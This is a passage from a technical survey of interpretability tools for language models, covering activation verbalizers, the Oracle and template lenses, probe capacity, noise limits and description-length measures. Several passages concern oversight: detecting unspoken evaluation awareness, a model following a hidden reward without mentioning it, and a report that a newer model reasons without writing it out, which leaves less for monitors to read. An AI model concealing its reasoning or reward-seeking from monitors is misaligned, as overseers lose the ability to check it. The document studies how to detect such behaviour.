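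Their experiments with edited descriptions are more informative. In one, the system prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of the model's activations, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations as it ran. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they added a random vector.

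The edit never specified odd numbers as the answer, so the base model itself must have computed how to respond to the penalty. This shows that the reconstructor can translate words into directions that the base model uses. It is less direct evidence that the original description was accurate, because adding a direction that means "penalty" could change the model's behaviour regardless of what its activations represented before. An earlier edit, which replaced a planned rhyme about a rabbit with one about a mouse, worked only about half the time.

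Anthropic has used these descriptions to look for evaluation awareness, when a model suspects that it is being tested but doesn't say so. The verbalizer's own reasoning is a serious alternative explanation for any mention of testing in the descriptions. If the verbalizer recovered enough of a staged scenario, it could recognise the test even if the model had not, and its descriptions would mention testing more often on evaluations than on ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this pattern, and more realistic scenarios reduced it.

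They also steered the base model's activations to make it more or less likely to believe it was in a test, and the descriptions changed as expected. Steering is a better check than changing the scenario because it changes the model's internal state directly. It still can't show what the model believed without steering.

Other cases relied on outside evidence. Descriptions suggested that an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian because it had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then found training examples with prompts translated into English and replies left in the original language. They recommend this approach in general, using descriptions to find possible explanations and another method to test them.

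### Rebuilding activations from separate phrases

A language model that reconstructs activations from a whole description can do a lot of its own computation. The Oracle Lens, which Anthropic researchers describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), allows much less. One model, the oracle, proposes a set of phrases, and a second model converts each phrase into a vector. The oracle's reward depends on how closely a weighted sum of a few of these vectors, with no negative weights, matches the original activation.

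The second model learns its conversions from a simpler tool, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word without using it. The researchers ran the base model on these passages and averaged its activations at the point where the word would come next. The word's vector at a given layer is

t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

μ_w is the average activation for the word, μ is the average over all words, and Σ describes how the activations vary together. I is the identity matrix, and the small number λ keeps the calculation stable. The result is the direction that best separates passages leading to this word from other passages, much like the weights of a linear probe.

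The weighted sum is therefore the bottleneck, and it would distinguish A from B. In A, the average activations before the answers "odd" and "even" are the same, because parity is uncorrelated with each individual bit. The vectors for both words would be zero, so an oracle that computed the parity itself would not improve the match by reporting it. In B, the two averages differ at the parity unit, so naming the right answer would improve the match.

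The improvement would be small, since that unit accounts for only one twenty-first of the variance in B. An important conclusion that takes up little of the activation could therefore go unreported. Related concepts may also have similar vectors. If passages about America and passages leading to "dollar" produce similar activations, the oracle could earn some reward for "dollar" even when the base model represented only the country.

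The template lens gave useful readings in several examples. In a scenario about blackmail, a lens limited to single tokens found only the fragments "black" and "ext", while the template lens found the whole word. In another example, the model was asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the researchers swapped the vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven. The model's answer changed from Russian to German, which is good evidence that it uses these directions.

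Gong and colleagues' Concept Lens separates proposing a concept from checking it. The base model proposes phrases, given its original prompt and a likely first token from a single-token lens. A fixed calculation then compares each phrase's vector with the activation, ignoring the probability the model gave the phrase. The model can therefore use all its knowledge to find candidates without that knowledge raising their scores.

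On 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts that each required an unstated intermediate concept, the right concept reached the top ten in 36.6% or 54.5% of cases, depending on which single-token lens supplied the first tokens. With the template lens, it did so in 21.7%. Most failures occurred because the model didn't propose the right concept as a candidate. When Gong and colleagues added it to the candidates, it reached the top ten in at least 80.2% of cases on every model. A concept may therefore be missing from the results because the model never proposed it.

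Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read in its output. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses partly on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words.

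## What happens as models, probes and training sets grow

Hewitt and Liang, and later Voita and Titov, tested their methods on ELMo, which has 1,024 activations per token at each layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model by current standards, has 4,096, and the largest Llama 3.1 has 16,384. Probes have grown too, and some are now whole language models. Researchers can also train them on more labels.

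Growth in the base model, the probe and the training set loosens different limits on the probe. A wider base model passes more bits to the probe and gives a linear probe more weights. More labels let a probe learn more, and a larger probe can both learn more and compute more. But a limit that suits an easy question may be too tight for a hard one.

### Linear probes on wider activations

A linear probe has one weight per activation for each label, so it grows with the base model. In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many arbitrary labellings a linear classifier can fit. Take N points in d dimensions and give each point one of two labels, which allows 2ᴺ labellings. If every set of up to d points is linearly independent, a condition called general position, a linear classifier without an offset can fit exactly

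2 × Σ (N − 1 choose k), for k from 0 to d − 1

of them. When N is at most d, that is every labelling. When N is 2d, the sum covers half of a symmetrical row of Pascal's triangle, so the classifier can fit exactly half of the labellings.

In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of 4,096 points and half of all labellings of 8,192 points. With 5% more points than that, it can fit only about 1 in 200,000 labellings, so its capacity is about 2 bits per weight. The number of points at which it can fit half of all labellings is 2,048 for a model as wide as ELMo and 32,768 for one with 16,384 activations.

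Requiring a probe to be linear restricts it less when the model is wide. If a researcher trains a yes-or-no probe on 4,000 statements using Llama 3.1 8B's activations, the probe can probably fit all of them even if the labels are random, so only its accuracy on new statements is informative. On a control task, the probe could memorize random labels for roughly 8,000 words if each word always produced the same activations.

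A wide layer in the base model can also replace a probe's hidden layer. Suppose a base model expands 12 random bits into 4,096 units, each a random nonlinear function of the bits. If the activations for the 4,096 possible strings are in general position, some linear probe computes the parity of the bits exactly, even though the base model has no unit designed to compute parity. Other linear probes can compute every other yes-or-no function of the 12 bits. With 20 bits, the layer would need about half a million units for a linear probe to have an even chance of fitting an arbitrary labelling of all the strings. Training would probably require labels for nearly all the strings, so such a probe would still fail a test on new ones.

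Real activations are less spread out than Cover's points. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found that very few principal directions account for 95% of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. Cover's result depends on linear independence, not variance, so low-variance directions add as much capacity as high-variance ones. But a probe needs large weights to use low-variance directions. If regularisation penalises large weights, the probe may store much less than 2 bits per weight.

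### The noise budget in a wide model

Fixed noise also restricts a probe less on a wider model. If the noise has 100 times the power of the signal, each dimension can carry at most 0.0072 bits by the Gaussian formula. But 4,096 independent dimensions can carry up to 29 bits per token, and 16,384 can carry up to 118.

Naming one token takes far fewer bits. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) lists vocabularies of 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 and 248,000 for Qwen3.5, which require 17 and 18 bits. A probe needs only one more bit to identify a token when the vocabulary doubles, but the number of bits that can pass through the noise doubles with the model's width. To keep the limit at 29 bits in the wider model, a researcher would have to set the noise to 400 times the signal.

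In the parity example, suppose representation B spreads its 20 bits and their parity evenly over 4,096 units, with 195 copies of each value. Noise with 100 times the signal's power makes any one unit almost useless, but a probe can average the copies. It then reads the stored parity with 91.9% accuracy, compared with 51.4% if it has to compute the parity from the 20 bits. With the same noise, these accuracies rise to 99.7% and 95.0% in a model with 16,384 units and 780 copies of each value. A noise level that clearly separates reading from computing in one model may therefore barely separate them in a wider one.

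The limit of 29 bits assumes that the signal has equal power in every dimension. If the same total power lay in only 10 directions, as it might in the compressed middle layers that Li and Subramani found, the limit would be 11.7 bits, too few to identify most tokens. Noise shaped to match the variance in each direction would bring the limit back to 29 bits. A researcher therefore has to calculate the limit for each layer, because the ratio of noise to signal does not determine it.

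A variational bottleneck avoids this problem because it penalizes the total number of bits in the code, regardless of the base model's width. But a wider base model gives the encoder larger inputs and more weights, so the encoder may be better able to compute the answer before the penalty applies.

### Larger probes and reporters

Reporters built from language models are often trained through LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices added to a frozen model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures the capacity of these adapters by training them on sequences of random tokens. Each sequence takes 704 bits to encode, and the measure is how many of those bits the adapter saves.

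On Qwen2.5-1.5B, adapters stored 2.00 bits per parameter. This may be an underestimate, since the largest dataset, with 6,400 sequences, gave the highest figure. The 2.00 figure matches Cover's capacity for a linear classifier. But an adapter inside a language model is not linear, so the match may be a coincidence. At this rate, an adapter with a million parameters could store the parity of every 20-bit string and have almost half its capacity left.

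Size doesn't guarantee that training will use this capacity. On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B and on the Pythia models, the largest dataset gave a reading of zero after 16,000 steps. The Qwen adapter had learned the general statistics of random tokens, which reduced the code length of new sequences from 1,068 to about 840 bits, but no training sequence had fallen below 704 bits. With a smaller dataset or more steps, the same adapter could appear able to memorise much more.

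A larger reporter can also do more computation for each answer, which capacity measured with random labels doesn't include.

### More training labels

Additional labels affect accuracy and description length differently. Suppose a probe is trained on two tasks, both with yes-or-no labels. The real task follows a rule that the probe learns after 20 labels, each of which takes 1 bit to encode. The control task, described earlier, gives each of 400 words a random label. The probe is large enough to store all 400 labels, which also take 1 bit each.

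| Training labels | Real task, total bits | Real task, bits per label | Control, total bits | Control, bits per label | Control accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 89 | 0.89 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 | 367 | 0.37 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.002 | 400 | 0.04 | 100% |

Accuracy on the real task is 100% in every row, so selectivity falls from 39 points to zero as control accuracy rises to 100%. Meanwhile, the gap in total bits between the two tasks grows from 69 to 380. With enough labels, a probe of this size has no selectivity, but its total codelength still shows that it had to learn 20 times as much for the control task. Bits per label would hide this difference because they approach zero on both tasks.

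If a probe is too small to store all the words, its control accuracy levels off below 100%. It keeps making mistakes, so its total codelength grows in proportion to the number of labels. Real text also keeps introducing new words, so even a large probe's codelength never quite stops growing.

Total codelength can also obscure differences between tasks on large datasets. If both tasks leave 0.1 bits of unavoidable uncertainty per label, a million labels take more than 100,000 bits on either task, and the 380-bit gap is easy to miss. Excess description length removes this background by subtracting the bits the final probe would need to encode new data, so it gives a clearer comparison on large datasets than either selectivity or total codelength.

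### Harder questions and false negatives

A more capable base model may have done most of the computation needed to answer a question without storing the answer in a form that a simple probe can read. Suppose the question is the parity of 20 bits, and the model has computed the parity of the first 10 in one unit and the parity of the last 10 in another. The only remaining step is to check whether the two units differ. A linear probe can't do this and scores 50%, the same as on the raw bits. A probe that can combine two units scores 100%, and choosing the right pair among 22 units takes only 7.9 bits of information.

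A researcher who allowed only linear probes would wrongly conclude that the base model had done nothing towards the answer. Allowing the probe a little computation corrects this mistake, but if the base model left more steps undone, the limit would have to be looser, and eventually the probe could do the whole task itself. The same problem arises in Christiano and colleagues' worst case for reporters, where a direct translator for a very large base model may need more computation than a human simulator.

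Nadaf compared readouts of increasing power on six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The most restricted was the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer and is not trained on labels. Nadaf also steered each model by adding a vector that represents a task, such as giving a word's antonym. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering produced right answers, but the lens almost never ranked the right answer in its top ten at any layer.

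Giving the lens a learned scale and offset for each activation, about 8,000 parameters per layer, closed the gap in only 1 of the 14 cases in that test. A probe with a hidden layer, checked against a control task, succeeded in 5 of the 10. The logit lens was evidently too restrictive for these five, although the probe may have computed some of the answers itself. The other five might not be false negatives, because steering can cause a model to compute an answer that its unsteered activations never contained.

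Limiting a probe's training can have the same effect as limiting the probe itself. Wang and colleagues trained linear probes on Pythia-410M to predict how common a word is. Because the targets had a large average value and training was short, the probe's offset never reached that average. The probe scored −2.99, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Subtracting the average from the targets before training raised the score to 0.83, so the activations had contained the information even when the probe scored poorly.

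### Measurements across model sizes

Li and Subramani ran the broadest comparison of selectivity, covering 25 models from BERT Base, with 110 million parameters, to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. The models' training data ranged from 200 million to 18 trillion tokens. For each layer, they trained a linear probe and a probe with 64 hidden units to predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the base word that "walk" and "walked" share. The control task gave each word form a random label.

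Linear probes predicted English inflection with 90% to 100% accuracy at nearly every layer. Selectivity stayed between about 40 and 60 points across models and languages, so the probes got only about 30% to 60% of the random labels right. Control tasks therefore remained useful at widths of up to 4,096. Penalizing large weights and testing on words missing from the training data probably helped.

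Selectivity was close to zero for lexemes. We can infer little about the base models from this, because a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, so the real task requires about as much memorising as the control. For both properties, linear probes were on average more selective than probes with a hidden layer, as Hewitt and Liang had found on ELMo.

The lexeme scores also measure how readable word identity is, which affects how easily a probe can memorise. In English, lexemes were more readable in the deeper layers of decoders with more than 5 billion parameters than in those of smaller decoders. But lexemes tended to become less readable during the pretraining of two of these larger models, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Larger models usually also train for longer, so it is hard to predict whether memorising will be easier or harder for probes on future models. The larger and smaller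 decoders that Li and Subramani compared also differ in architecture and training data, so a difference between them can't be attributed to size alone.

Wang and colleagues compared linear probes on two models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. The probes predicted statistics about how often words and word sequences occur, and four of the five scores were slightly higher on the larger model. The largest gain was from 0.36 to 0.42, and the fifth score fell from 0.05 to 0.04. Pythia-1B is twice as wide, so its probes also had twice as many weights, which may explain some of the gains. Wang and colleagues recommend repeating their main analysis at other scales.

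Other studies have used control tasks on recent models without measuring a trend. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that probes with a hidden layer did much worse on random labels than on real ones in all five of its tasks, for both BERT-base and Sheared-Llama, a cut-down version of Llama. Mehrafarin and Konstas measured selectivity against a shuffled control on two models of about the same size and found similar averages, 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

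The other methods have a thinner record:

- **Description length.** Voita and Titov used ELMo, while Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used BERT and similar encoders. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) also uses a description-length probe, but no published study seems to compare codelengths across several sizes of one language model.
- **Variational bottlenecks.** Li and Eisner's parsing experiments used ELMo. Zhang and colleagues built their hallucination detector on vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters, but didn't vary the size within a family.
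- **Noise on activations.** Klubička and Kelleher used BERT and GloVe, and the effect of width on graded noise is still only a calculation.

### Eliciting an ability versus teaching one

The best evidence on how hard tasks are to learn at different model sizes comes from fine-tuning rather than probing. Donoway and colleagues summarise experiments that use excess description length to distinguish teaching a model something new from eliciting an ability it already has. The experiments covered Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, on tasks including arithmetic and reasoning.

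The excess per token fell steadily as the training set grew when fine-tuning elicited an ability, because the first examples supplied most of what the model needed. When fine-tuning taught a new ability, the excess rose before it fell. Both patterns held across the models tested. Donoway and colleagues explain the rise with a task made up of separate parts, where a learner must see every part before it can generalise. With 100 equally common parts, this takes 519 examples on average, and examples become more valuable as fewer parts remain unseen. Learning the format of the answers can distort the early part of the curve, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself.

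In the strongest test, the researchers taught a model a skill that the main task required, such as multiplication written with a different operator, before fine-tuning it on that task. The information needed for the main task then fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from teaching to eliciting. Since the task stayed the same, the change must have come from the model's prior knowledge. Randomly shuffling the labels brought the excess close to zero, as the theory predicts.

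*Bits That Count* applies the same measure to a wider range of tasks, including reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large share of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of trained parameters instead. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The relationship held across model sizes and families.

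Donoway and colleagues also report how much an adapter can absorb before it does worse than full fine-tuning. The threshold was above 1 bit per parameter for teaching, which is consistent with the 2 bits that adapters stored in the memorisation experiment. For eliciting, it was 0.01 to 0.1 bits. Adapters can store far more than that, so the eliciting threshold probably doesn't measure storage. Donoway and colleagues leave the reason for these values open.

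These results suggest that a limit on learned bits would only weakly constrain reporters built from capable language models. Training just 100 parameters, which hold at most 3,200 bits at 32 bits each, can bring out much of an ability. A few examples might therefore elicit either a human simulator or a direct translator, and more pretraining could reduce the number of bits needed to learn either one.

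Donoway and colleagues' test of prior knowledge could help if researchers applied it to the base model alone. They could teach the base model a new skill, start the reporter from the same weights as before, and measure whether the reporter needs fewer bits to answer questions that depend on the skill. A large drop would be evidence that the reporter uses what the base model learned. If the reporter had the skill from the start, it would need few bits both before and after the base model learned it.
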